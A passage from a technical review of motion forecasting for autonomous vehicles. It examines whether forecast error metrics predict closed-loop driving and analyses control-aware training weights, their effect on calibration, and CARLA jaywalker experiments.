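At 30 Hz, the planner has 33 ms per step. If forecasts run one after another, that is enough time for about 33 constant-velocity forecasts or one from HiVT, while KNN would not finish one. With a slow predictor, DESPOT has to choose an action when its search has barely begun, and a more accurate forecast can't make up for the futures it didn't examine. The predictors therefore fall into three groups by speed, though the order within each group varies.

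With more planning time, the slow predictors improved most, and LSTM overtook constant velocity at 1 Hz. But constant acceleration performed best at both slower settings, so the elaborate networks didn't come out ahead in this simulator even with thirty times the planning time. How much a predictor's slowness hurts driving also depends on the planner. RVO uses one set of forecasts per step, and its results were the same in both experiments.

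### Mismatches when nobody reacts

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with newer predictors and scenes from real traffic. They tested three neural networks (MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot), each at full size and in a reduced "Mini" version, along with simple rules of motion and an oracle that supplies the recorded future.

The cars drove in nuPlan, a simulator built on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Bouzidi and colleagues picked 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were on course to reach the same point at nearly the same time. All other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did, so the traffic was the same for every predictor.

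One planner, MPCC, plans around the single most likely path for each road user. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner, which prepares separate plans for different possible paths. All the plans begin with the same moves, so the car can wait to see which paths the road users take. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the ego vehicle is at fault for a collision.

| Predictor | minADE while driving | MPCC score (collisions) | Contingency planner score (collisions) |
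|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 0.693 (10%) | 0.836 (4%) |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 0.585 (14%) | 0.790 (8%) |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 m | 0.580 (14%) | 0.805 (4%) |
| Simple rules of motion | 1.52 or 2.93 m | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

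The oracle has the best score with both planners, so accuracy matters. But even with perfect forecasts, MPCC collided in six of the 50 scenes. It also drove as well with the simple rules as with any of the networks, while the contingency planner did worst with the simple rules. A better predictor seems worthwhile only if the planner can use the improved forecasts.

Small differences in error mattered much less. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and an error 11 cm larger than Wayformer's, yet it had the best driving score of the six networks with the contingency planner. For comparison, less than 15 cm separates the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. Accuracy and driving were still related, as the rank correlation between low error and a high score with the contingency planner works out at 0.6 across the six networks. With 50 scenes, each collision counts for 2 percentage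 points, so the exact order shouldn't carry much weight.

Because nobody in these scenes reacted to the ego vehicle, the dynamics gap can't explain the mismatch. Measuring the error while driving didn't remove it either. Bouzidi and colleagues point instead to how much a forecast jumps from one moment to the next. They measure this *temporal consistency* by comparing where two successive forecasts place a road user at the same future instant:

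$$\text{TC}=\frac{\lVert \hat y_{t+N\mid t}-\hat y_{t+N\mid t+1}\rVert}{v_t},$$

where $\hat y_{t+N\mid t}$ is the position forecast at time $t$ for $N$ steps later and $v_t$ is the road user's speed. Lower is better. The two AutoBot versions scored 5.5 and 6.1, and the other networks between 2.6 and 3.2.

Suppose the forecast for pedestrian A alternates between crossing and waiting. A planner that plans for only the likelier path will brake, release the brakes and brake again. Prediction benchmarks don't detect this because they evaluate one forecast per scene. The contingency planner prepares for both paths whichever is likelier, which may be why it handled AutoBot's forecasts better than MPCC did.

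### Forecasts with the wrong amount of uncertainty

A forecast's stated uncertainty also affects driving when the planner uses it. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, tested three predictors with a planner that keeps out of any area where another road user might plausibly be. The wider the forecast's spread, the larger this area. They used nuPlan with simulated drivers who react to the ego vehicle. These are the results for forecasts eight seconds ahead:

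| Predictor | minADE | NLL | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 1,720 | 0.72 |
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 3.29 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 1.95 | 0.79 |

The forecaster that led to the best driving has the worst minADE. NLL, which also scores the stated uncertainty, ranks the two networks in the same order as their driving performance, and Shah and colleagues conclude that it predicts planning performance better than displacement error does. The constant-velocity model fits that conclusion poorly. Its NLL is terrible because it assigns the same narrow spread to every forecast, yet the car drove much better with it than with Trajectron++.

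Their second experiment isolates the effect of uncertainty more cleanly. They multiplied the spread (the covariance) of HAICU's forecasts by a constant without moving their centres. The driving score was 0.77 with a third of the original spread and 0.64 with five times the original spread. The wide forecasts left the car less room, and it made less progress. An error measured from the centre of the forecast would be the same in both cases.

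### Perfect forecasts that don't help

Some planners drive no better even with perfect forecasts of what other road users will do. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested planners that combine prediction and planning by replacing their forecasts with perfect ones or removing them. It scored the driving from 0 to 100 in traffic that reacts to the car. The tests covered ordinary scenes from a standard nuPlan test set and hard scenes, including ones with jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic.

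| Planner and scenes | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP, ordinary | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| DTPP, hard | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP, ordinary | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| DIPP, hard | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

In one ordinary scene, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian when given perfect forecasts but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate ones. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that these planners don't use forecasts properly. One possible reason is that the planners learned alongside a noisy predictor and adapted to its output, so exact forecasts are unfamiliar input. The study's "no forecasts" condition fills the input with zeros, which is also unfamiliar and may exaggerate how much the planners need forecasts.

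Tests of a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed gave a similar result. In replayed traffic it scored 92.8 with constant-velocity forecasts, 93.8 with perfect ones and 41.1 with none. The planner needs rough forecasts of where others will be, but in ordinary scenes more accurate ones barely improve its score. Giving it better manoeuvres to choose from helped far more in the hard scenes, where Distelzweig and colleagues raised its score from 41.9 to 63.7.

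PDM-Closed could not be tested with perfect forecasts in reactive traffic, because it makes its forecasts before choosing a plan. In such traffic, what another driver does can depend on whether the ego vehicle pulls out, so no single forecast made beforehand can be right for every plan. A perfect predictor would have to give a separate forecast for each plan under consideration.

### Evidence that lower loss brings better driving

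The most substantial evidence that forecast scores do predict driving performance comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes forecasting models that share one design but were trained with increasing amounts of compute. The team briefly retrained each model to plan for the ego vehicle along a given route, then tested it in 30-second simulated drives among a mix of replayed and reacting road users. As training compute increased, both the models' loss on recorded data and the number of failed drives fell.

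The report attributes the contrary findings of other studies, including Bouzidi and colleagues', to comparing models that differ in design, size and training objective all at once. This is plausible for comparisons such as Wayformer against AutoBot, but it doesn't fully explain the result for MTR and MTR-Mini, which share a design. The larger model had the lower error but drove no better. However, Bouzidi and colleagues changed only the size of the network, while the Waymo series increased model size and data together.

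The Waymo result also bears on a somewhat different question, because the forecasting model in these tests was itself the driver, with no separate planner that could ignore or misuse its output. A drive counted as failed if it caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. Two of the three kinds of failure are therefore departures from recorded human driving, which the models learned to imitate. The result supports using loss to compare versions of one model, but gives much less support for using it to choose between unrelated predictors.

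### A score that mixes error and diversity

The score that Da and colleagues propose, which favours diverse forecasts in critical scenes and accurate ones in simple scenes, is meant to track driving better than displacement error does. If $P_c$ is their classifier's probability that a scene is critical, the score is

$$\text{Score}=P_c\cdot\text{GAD}-(1-P_c)\cdot\text{ADE}.$$

GAD, the diversity measure, is proportional to the area over which the predicted positions spread. It is the average of $\sqrt{\det\Sigma_t}$ over all steps and forecasts, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of the predicted positions at step $t$.

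In one study, researchers ran the same planner with three predictors on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios and correlated each forecast score with driving performance. They reversed the sign of ADE so that any score that predicts driving performance well should have a positive correlation.

| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Diversity (GAD) alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
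| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Only the combined score consistently correlates with driving performance in the expected direction, but the correlations are weak, accounting for 3% to 7% of the variation in performance.

Each figure is also a correlation across scenes for one predictor at a time. It shows whether the car drove better in scenes where that predictor scored well, but not whether the score would pick the best of several predictors. Differences between scenes may also explain why the correlation for ADE has the wrong sign. On a fast, open road, forecasts cover more distance and miss by more metres, but the car also makes good progress with little braking. In these tests, larger errors did go with more efficient and more comfortable driving.

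For MTR and Wayformer, the combined score correlates positively with driving performance, even though both of its components correlate negatively. The weight $P_c$ probably explains this. With an ADE of 2 m and a diversity of 0.3, raising $P_c$ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the score from −1.77 to +0.07, although the forecasts are the same. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the classifier's assessment of the scene. Correlating $P_c$ alone with driving performance would test this.

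Diversity alone correlates strongly with better driving for AutoBot but with worse driving for the other two models, so wide forecasts aren't reliably good for driving. In critical scenes, the formula's score nevertheless keeps rising as forecasts spread out, even if they cover places a road user could never reach. Da and colleagues suggest a cap based on how far a road user could travel at the speed limit.

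### What current benchmarks test

Most current closed-loop benchmarks rate a whole driving system, so a good result doesn't show whether the predictor was responsible. According to *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), no existing benchmark tests forecasts with several possible paths while the car repeatedly replans.

Some benchmarks instead apply a cheap open-loop score to the ego vehicle's plan. NAVSIM compares a four-second plan with the recorded movements of everyone else and calculates

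$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the road. TTC rates time to collision, C rates comfort, and EP rates progress. An at-fault collision can cancel out all the other scores.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*) collected published results for systems that had also driven in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. For eight systems, the rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score was 0.90. For a separate set of seven, the correlation between the driving score and the distance from the planned to the recorded path was −0.36, which is in the expected direction but too weak to distinguish from chance. The two sets used slightly different driving scores, so the comparison isn't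 exact. But the results suggest that an open-loop score can predict closed-loop driving across different designs if it measures the consequences of a plan.

Progress was the best single predictor in PDMS, at 0.83, while the collision term reached only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so this term barely distinguished them. SafeDrive had the best safety ratings of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving slowly. Weighing safety against delay differently would change the ranking.

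Dangerous situations are a harder test. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a benchmark of 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned driving systems succeeded in 62% of cases, while a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably lead to better driving in these events.

Closed-loop results also depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave. In nuPlan's reactive mode, vehicles keep their distance using a simple rule, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements, so pedestrian A would step out in front of any car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested what happens when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Replayed traffic often hit the ego vehicle, while traffic controlled by learned models did so much less often. But the models that reproduced recordings most closely didn't always react best. MTR, used here to simulate traffic,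 had a higher ADE than another model, CTG, but caused fewer collisions with the ego vehicle.

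## Weighting training examples by their effect on the car's controls

A predictor trained for likelihood learns as much from a pedestrian strolling along the pavement as from one who makes the car brake. McAllister and colleagues keep likelihood as the objective but multiply each road user's share of it by a weight, which is large if errors about that road user would change the car's controls. They call the result *control-aware prediction objectives*. Write $x$ for the past observations, $y_a$ for the recorded future of road user $a$, $q_\theta$ for the predictor with parameters $\theta$, and $w_a$ for the weight. The training loss is

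$$L(\theta)=-\sum_a w_a\,\log q_\theta(y_a\mid x),$$

which is the ordinary negative log likelihood when every weight is 1.

The planner enters this loss only through $w_a$. Training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\sum_a w_a\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(y_a\mid x)$$

and treats $w_a$ as a fixed number, so the planner only has to return controls for a given set of forecasts. It can contain graph search or hand-written rules. The toy planner's braking jumps from 0 to 2 m/s² when the forecast for pedestrian A crosses the edge of the lane. Its slope is zero while A's forecast stays on the kerb, so a method that differentiated through the planner would learn nothing from that mistake.

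### Attention weights

McAllister and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the weights. One uses a neural network that learns from recordings to forecast the ego vehicle's path along with everyone else's. Forecasting the ego vehicle's path amounts to imitating the planner that drove it. To do so, the network assigns each road user a share of attention, $\alpha_a(x)$, and these shares become the weights:

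$$L(\theta)=-\sum_a \alpha_a(x)\log q_\theta(y_a\mid x)-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{ego}}\mid x).$$

This takes little compute, because training never has to run the real planner. But attention is only a moderate guide to influence. *Importance is in your attention* tested this on 2,000 nuPlan samples by removing road users one at a time and measuring how far the network's forecast of the ego vehicle's path shifted. The correlation between attention and the size of the shift was 0.48 for the road user with the most attention, 0.34 for the second and 0.21 for the third. These figures measure influence on the network's forecast, which may differ from what a planner would do.

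### Counterfactual weights

The other algorithm asks the planner directly. For each road user:

1. Run the planner on everyone's recorded future, $y$, to get the controls $\pi(y)$.
2. Draw $K$ sample forecasts for road user $a$ from the predictor.
3. Replace $a$'s recorded future with each sample in turn, leave everyone else's as it was, and run the planner again.
4. Take the largest change in the controls as the weight.

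As a formula, with $y_{-a}$ for the recorded futures of everyone except $a$,

$$w_a=\max_{k\le K}\bigl\lVert \pi(y)-\pi\bigl(y_{-a},\hat y_a^{(k)}\bigr)\bigr\rVert_1 .$$

In the toy scene, A steps out and the planner brakes at 2 m/s². If any of the samples keeps A on the kerb, braking falls to 0 and A's weight is 2. No forecast for car C behind the ego vehicle changes the braking, so C's weight is 0. (A planner that did consider traffic behind would give C a positive weight, so a zero is only as safe as the planner that produced it.)

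| Recorded future | Samples from the predictor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A steps out | At least one keeps A on the kerb | 2 |
| A steps out | All place A in the lane, 2 m too far up the road | 0.15 |
| A waits | At least one has A step out | 2 |
| A waits | All keep A on the kerb | 0 |
| C follows | Any | 0 |

The weight therefore depends on the predictor's current mistakes as well as on the road user. Once every sample for A is nearly right, A's weight is small. A's weight is also 2 when A waits but a sample wrongly predicts that A steps out, because the formula ignores whether braking increases or decreases.

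This weighting adds computing time. For a scene with 20 road users and 10 samples for each, the planner must run 201 times whenever training updates the weights.

McAllister and colleagues define a separate weight for each road user in their text, but their table of objectives gives a single weight for the joint forecast, $\lVert\pi(y)-\pi(\hat y)\rVert_1$, computed by replacing all the recorded paths with sampled ones at once. In the toy scene, a joint sample that keeps A on the kerb changes the braking by 2 m/s², and this weight then applies to the likelihood of the whole scene, including C. The joint weight therefore emphasises important scenes, but only individual weights can emphasise the important people within them. It isn't clear which version produced the published results.

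Weighting road users individually can miss a danger that weighting them jointly would catch, for the same reason that deleting them one at a time fails when two cross together. If pedestrian B steps out at the same time as A, 1 m farther up the road, moving only A back to the kerb reduces the car's braking from 2 to 1.92 m/s², and moving only B back changes nothing. Both weights are therefore close to zero, even though a forecast that kept both pedestrians on the kerb would be disastrous.

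*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes the same problem at a junction where two approaching cars each force the ego vehicle to give way. Its method starts from an empty road, adds one road user at a time and measures how far Autoware's planned path moves, so both cars count as relevant. The paper uses this method to measure relevance, not to train a predictor, but it would also work for training weights. However, it would give a large weight to a pedestrian beyond a stopped lorry, even though the car has to stop for the lorry anyway.

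They also trained a small model to estimate the result without running the planner. After training on 10,000 simulated scenarios at one junction, the model had a typical error of 0.5 m on a scale of up to 10.4 m, and it took 0.9 ms per road user. That would remove most of the computation, at least at a junction the model was trained on.

### How weighting changes the forecast probabilities

Weighting training examples can focus limited data and model capacity on the road users who matter, or it can change the probabilities that the predictor would output even with unlimited data.

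To separate the two, imagine a predictor flexible enough to output any distribution, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the true one. If the weight depends on the outcome $y$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)\log q(y\mid x).$$

Dividing by the constant $Z=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$ turns $p\,w/Z$ into a probability distribution and the loss into the cross-entropy between that distribution and $q$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two are equal, so the best forecast is

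$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{w(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}w(x,y')\,p(y'\mid x)} .$$

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), a paper on judging forecasts of extreme events, states the same result for continuous outcomes. If the weight depends only on $x$, it cancels and the best forecast is the true distribution. Attention weights are of this kind. They can make training focus more on one road user than another, but they don't favor forecasts that misstate anyone's chance of crossing.

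Counterfactual weights do depend on the outcome. Suppose A has a 5% chance of stepping out, the predictor is calibrated (it reports 5%) and training draws ten samples. If A does step out, almost certainly at least one sample has A waiting, so the weight is 2. If A waits, the weight is 2 only when at least one sample has A stepping out, which happens with probability $1-0.95^{10}=0.40$. The average weight in that case is 0.80. The best-fitting forecast then gives A a chance of crossing of

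$$\frac{0.05\times 2}{0.05\times 2+0.95\times 0.80}=0.116,$$

or about 12%.

As the predictor learns, its samples change, and so do the weights. With a forecast of 12%, more samples have A stepping out, which gives more weight to the cases in which A waits, so the next fit would lower the forecast to 7%. If the predictor instead learns in small steps, as neural networks do, the forecast settles at about 8%. The table compares this with other training rules in the same two-outcome example.

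| Training rule | After one full reweighting | Where small steps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood, or weights that depend only on the past | 5% | 5% |
| Largest change over 10 samples | 12% | 8% |
| Largest change over 100 samples | 5% | 5% |
| Average change over the samples | 50% | 19% |
| Control error alone, no likelihood | n/a | 0% |

With 100 samples, nearly every set includes both outcomes, so the largest change is the same whichever one happens and the distortion disappears. The extra caution in this example therefore comes from drawing few samples, but more samples don't always remove the distortion. If A might also run out closer to the car and force it to brake at 8 m/s², the possible braking levels are 0, 2 and 8 m/s². Even with unlimited samples, the largest change would be 8 m/s² when the actual level is 0 or 8, and 6 m/s² when it is 2.

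The average change, which McAllister and colleagues also tried, distorts the forecast much more. The last rule drops likelihood and trains the predictor only to reduce control error, the difference between the controls the car chooses with forecasts and those it would choose with the true futures. Because needless braking and failing to brake count equally, always predicting the more likely outcome gives the lowest average error, so the predictor learns to predict that A never steps out.

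### Deliberate caution or lost calibration

Forecasting a 5% danger as 8% or 12% is a sensible precaution with some planners. For example, a planner that sees a single sampled future for each pedestrian will see pedestrian A step out in only 5% of its plans if the predictor is calibrated. In *CAPO*, a web page about the method, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) describe a cyclist who has a 95% chance of turning right and a 5% chance of crossing the road, and ask whether 95% of a predictor's samples should really show the cyclist turning right.

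For a planner that weighs probabilities against penalties, the answer should be yes. With the earlier penalties of 1 for braking and 20 for failing to brake when A steps out, braking is worthwhile only if the chance of A stepping out is above 5%. If the true chance is 3%, driving on is better, with an expected penalty of 0.6. Training with ten samples would produce a forecast of about 6%, so the car would brake. The penalty of 20 already accounts for the danger, so inflating the forecast counts it twice.

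The weighting favours the rarer outcome, even when that makes the forecast less cautious. If A is at a crossing and has a 95% chance of stepping out, the same calculation lowers the forecast to 88% after one reweighting, which understates an almost certain danger.

Lerch and colleagues show that this kind of scoring can favor a bad forecaster over a good one. In their simulation, one forecaster knows everything that can be known about the next observation, and another always adds 2.5 to the first one's forecast. Over all observations, the first forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the second's is 6.96. Over the highest 5% of observations, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the second forecaster scores better. Similarly, a predictor judged only on the pedestrians who crossed could outscore a better one by forecasting that everyone will cross.

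They also discuss scores that emphasise some outcomes and still reward honest probabilities. One is the censored likelihood score,

$$-w(y)\log q(y)-\bigl(1-w(y)\bigr)\log\Bigl(1-\int w(z)\,q(z)\,dz\Bigr),$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Set $w=1$ for paths that enter the lane and $w=0$ for paths that stay on the pavement. If A enters the lane, the score depends on the probability given to the exact path. If A stays out of it, the score depends only on the total probability of staying out, so the predictor needn't care where on the pavement A walks. But its best forecast of a 5% chance is still 5%.

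That is close to the aim of control-aware training, though the weight would have to be a fixed function of the path rather than a number that changes with the predictor's samples. Lerch and colleagues found little advantage over plain likelihood in using such scores to tell good forecasts from bad ones. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) is more favourable and reports that the scores help when a forecast does well in the region of interest and badly elsewhere. A predictor with limited capacity that concentrates on people entering the road would fit that description.

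If caution is the aim, a developer can also add it openly. Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022), in *RAP*, a follow-up by largely the same team, leave the ordinary predictor as it is and train an extra component that shifts its samples towards futures that are costly for the ego vehicle's plan. A setting $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 controls the shift. The average cost over the shifted forecasts $q_\sigma$ should equal the average over the worst $1-\sigma$ of the original ones, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

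$$\mathbb E_{q_\sigma}[c]=\text{CVaR}_\sigma(c).$$

If the pedestrian has a 5% chance of crossing and the car plans to drive on, the worst half of the futures contains all the crossings, so $\sigma=0.5$ doubles the forecast chance of crossing to 10%. The forecast rises to 25% at $\sigma=0.8$ and 100% at $\sigma=0.95$. The shift is always towards danger, and $\sigma=0$ gives the ordinary forecast.

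In their simulation, a car met a pedestrian who walked 25% more slowly than in training, which made a collision more likely. With 64 samples, the average collision-risk cost was 0.44 for an ordinary predictor and planner, 0.37 with a cautious planner and 0.34 with a cautious predictor. With one sample, the cautious planner's cost rose to 0.46, while the cautious predictor's stayed at 0.34. Shifting the forecasts is therefore most useful when the planner can examine only a few of them. McAllister and colleagues also tested their weights in that situation.

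The method needs a differentiable cost, and its forecasts can be cautious about the wrong path. On recordings from the Waymo dataset, it had to predict where the ego vehicle would go, and in one case it shifted the forecasts towards a path that the ego vehicle didn't take.

### Jaywalkers in CARLA

McAllister and colleagues tested their objectives on a 200 m stretch of road in the CARLA simulator. There were pedestrians on the pavements, and occasionally one crossed the road at right angles at 2 m/s. The planner was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets acceleration from the car's speed and the distance to whatever is ahead. It controlled only the car's speed and stopped the car short of the nearest forecast collision.

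Most of the predictors use R2P2, a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over motion in the next three seconds. The counterfactual versions drew ten samples during training and passed one to the planner at test time. An oracle drew five samples per pedestrian from the simulator's true distribution, and the planner reacted to the most threatening one.

Each method drove 100 episodes. An episode ended when the car reached the end of the road, hit a pedestrian or took longer than 60 seconds.

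| Training objective | Collisions | Exact test against likelihood | Speed | ADE | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 11 | | 9.97 m/s | 2.09 m | 0.59 |
| Largest change in control | 1 | p = 0.005 | 9.46 m/s | 2.14 m | 0.55 |
| Average change in control | 7 | p = 0.46 | 8.86 m/s | 2.29 m | 0.58 |
| Gradient at the forecast | 4 | p = 0.10 | 9.53 m/s | 1.98 m | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the true path | 9 | p = 0.81 | 9.74 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.60 |
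| Control error alone | 14 | p = 0.67 | 10.45 m/s | 3.48 m | 0.63 |
| Oracle (true distribution) | 2 | p = 0.02 | 10.54 m/s | 1.58 m | 0.51 |

The two gradient rows adapt planning sensitivity to training, using the slope of the controls instead of the slope of a planning cost.

The p-values were calculated for this report using Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and are not from the paper. If chance alone divided the 12 collisions between two sets of 100 episodes, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur 0.5% of the time. Multiplying that by eight, to account for the paper's eight alternatives to plain likelihood, still gives a result just under the usual 5% limit.

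So the largest-change weights very probably did reduce collisions in this scenario, but there are too few episodes to tell whether they are the best method. Comparing their one collision with four for gradient weighting gives p = 0.37, and comparing it with two for the oracle gives p = 1. To reliably distinguish true collision rates of 1% and 4%, each method would need more than 400 episodes. The test also accounts only for chance variation between episodes. Retraining a predictor from a different random start could change its collision count, and the paper gives only one count per method.

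Two further rows, on attention, use a different network. With attention weighting, collisions fell from 11 to 9 (p = 0.81) and control error almost didn't change. These cars averaged about 14 m/s, roughly 45% faster than the cars with learned R2P2 predictors, so comparing their collisions directly with the others' would be unfair.

The main result also shows that displacement error is a poor guide to collisions. The predictor with 1 collision had a slightly worse ADE than the one with 11. McAllister and colleagues take the fewer collisions and lower control error as evidence that weighting helps the predictor learn what matters for controlling the car.

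Extra caution could also explain some of the improvement. McAllister and colleagues made pedestrians more likely to cross in the tests than in training, to make the task harder. A predictor that exaggerates the chance of crossing would do better in these tests even if it had learned nothing more about pedestrians. The cars' speeds fit this explanation. In the two-outcome example, the forecast settles at 5% with plain likelihood, 8% with the largest change and 19% with the average change, and the cars get slower in the same order.

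Exaggeration alone probably wouldn't reduce the control error. With one sample per plan, raising the forecast from 5% to 8% in the toy example increases the average control error from 0.19 to 0.25 m/s², because the extra braking is mostly unnecessary. In CARLA, however, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.55, closing half of the gap to the oracle, so the predictor seems to have also improved where it mattered. But a slower car meets different situations, so the two CARLA figures aren't strictly comparable. Giving the planner five samples from the plain predictor, as the oracle had, would have been a good test. In the 5% example, at least one sample would then include a crossing in 23% of plans, with no change to the training.

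Of the R2P2 versions, the one trained on control error alone had the most collisions and, oddly, the highest control error. Its car was also the fastest of the learned R2P2 versions, as one would expect if the predictor had learned to forecast that pedestrians wouldn't cross. Missing gradients may have contributed, since the predictor learns nothing from a pedestrian whose forecast doesn't affect the planner. Likelihood always provides a direction in which to improve, which is a good reason to keep it as the training objective and use the planner only to weight the examples.

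The same planner supplied the weights and drove the car in the tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a predictor trained with one planner's weights would help another planner. The planner in the tests also could not choose the car's steering, so it could give zero weight to a cyclist whom a real car would steer around. McAllister and colleagues say that finding a clear best method would take tests in other settings.

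### Larger networks and later versions

The calculation of the best-fitting forecast assumes that training minimizes the weighted loss over the true distribution. Large neural networks may instead fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves little error for the weights to trade off between examples.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weighting affected the networks early in training, but the effect mostly disappeared after enough training. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting parameters (78%). Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting,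 did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the effect theoretically, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported the same fading in new experiments. These studies concern classification, where a network can get every training example right. Forecasting an uncertain future is a different task, and the changes in CARLA suggest that the weights' effect had not faded there. But with a large predictor, the strength of control-aware weighting may depend on two training choices unrelated to driving: when to stop and how heavily to penalise large parameters.

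More recent driving models use a gentler form of weighting, in which every road user keeps its ordinary share of the loss and important ones get an addition. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FocalAD*, a model that goes from camera images to a plan, compute an interaction score for each road user and select the five highest. The loss is then

$$L=L_{\text{motion}}+\sum_{i\in\text{top }5}w_i\,L_{\text{motion}}(i),$$

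where $L_{\text{motion}}$ is the usual forecasting loss over everyone and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The scores come from the network itself, as attention weights do, and not from running a planner with different forecasts. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) applies a similar rule to a model that generates driving video. Every part of the image keeps a weight of one, and the parts that show other road users get more, whether or not they affect the plan.

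Sun and colleagues tested the added loss separately from the rest of their design. On nuScenes recordings, it cut the share of plans that led to a collision from 0.12% to 0.09%. On a set of 156 artificially dangerous scenarios, the share fell from 1.11% to 0.97%. Both results are open-loop, and a few scenes could account for the differences. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the complete model succeeded on 17.3% of 220 routes, against 16.7% for SparseDrive, the model it builds on, a difference of about one route.

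## Training a predictor on the planner's costs

Control-aware weights change how much each road user counts in training, but the predictor still learns only to give more probability to what people did. A predictor can also learn from the plan that its forecasts lead to. With $\hat y$ for the forecasts, $y$ for the true futures, $\pi$ for the planner and $c$ for the cost of a plan, the loss becomes

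$$L=L_{\text{acc}}(\hat y,y)+\alpha\,c\bigl(\pi(\hat y),\,y\bigr).$$

$L_{\text{acc}}$ is an ordinary forecasting loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second, planning term. The planning term is decision regret plus the cost of the plan made with the true futures. That cost doesn't depend on the forecasts, so minimising the planning term is the same as minimising regret.

If the planner minimises expected cost, this loss gives no reason to exaggerate a danger, as control-aware weights can. Let $p$ be the true probabilities, $q$ the forecast ones and $u^*(q)$ the action that the planner chooses when it relies on $q$. Then

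$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\,c\bigl(u^*(p),y\bigr)\le\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\,c\bigl(u^*(q),y\bigr),$$

because $u^*(p)$ is by definition the action with the lowest expected cost under $p$. An honest forecast therefore does at least as well as any other. But many dishonest ones do equally well. In the earlier braking example, the car brakes whether the forecast is 6% or 60%, so the plan's cost can't distinguish the two. Only the accuracy term can.

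### Choosing among candidate plans

*TIP* (Huang, Rosman and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) adds a task term of this kind to an accuracy term. It needs only a utility for each candidate ego plan given what the other road user does, not the planner's algorithm. The task term favours forecasts that help the planner pick a good candidate.

In the toy scene, the candidate plans might be to continue or to stop, with a penalty of 100 for hitting pedestrian A and 5 for stopping. If the predicted probability that A crosses is $p$, the expected utilities are $-100p$ for continuing and $-5$ for stopping. Training can change which plan scores higher by changing $p$ alone. The utility could therefore include a yes-or-no collision check, which has no useful gradient, as long as training replaces the hard choice between plans with a smooth one.

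Raising $\alpha$ improved task performance but made the forecasts less accurate. More worryingly, a predictor trained for one planner's utility did worse than an ordinary predictor under a different planner's utility. The inequality above doesn't apply in this case because it assumes that training and driving use the same cost. A team that changes its planner may therefore have to retrain its predictor.

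### Sending a gradient through the planner

*DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) requires much more of the planner, because the training signal passes through it. Trajectron++ first forecasts the other road user's movements. The planner then builds candidate paths from eight accelerations and three sideways offsets for each nearby lane, discards those the car couldn't drive, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Finally, a controller refines that path.

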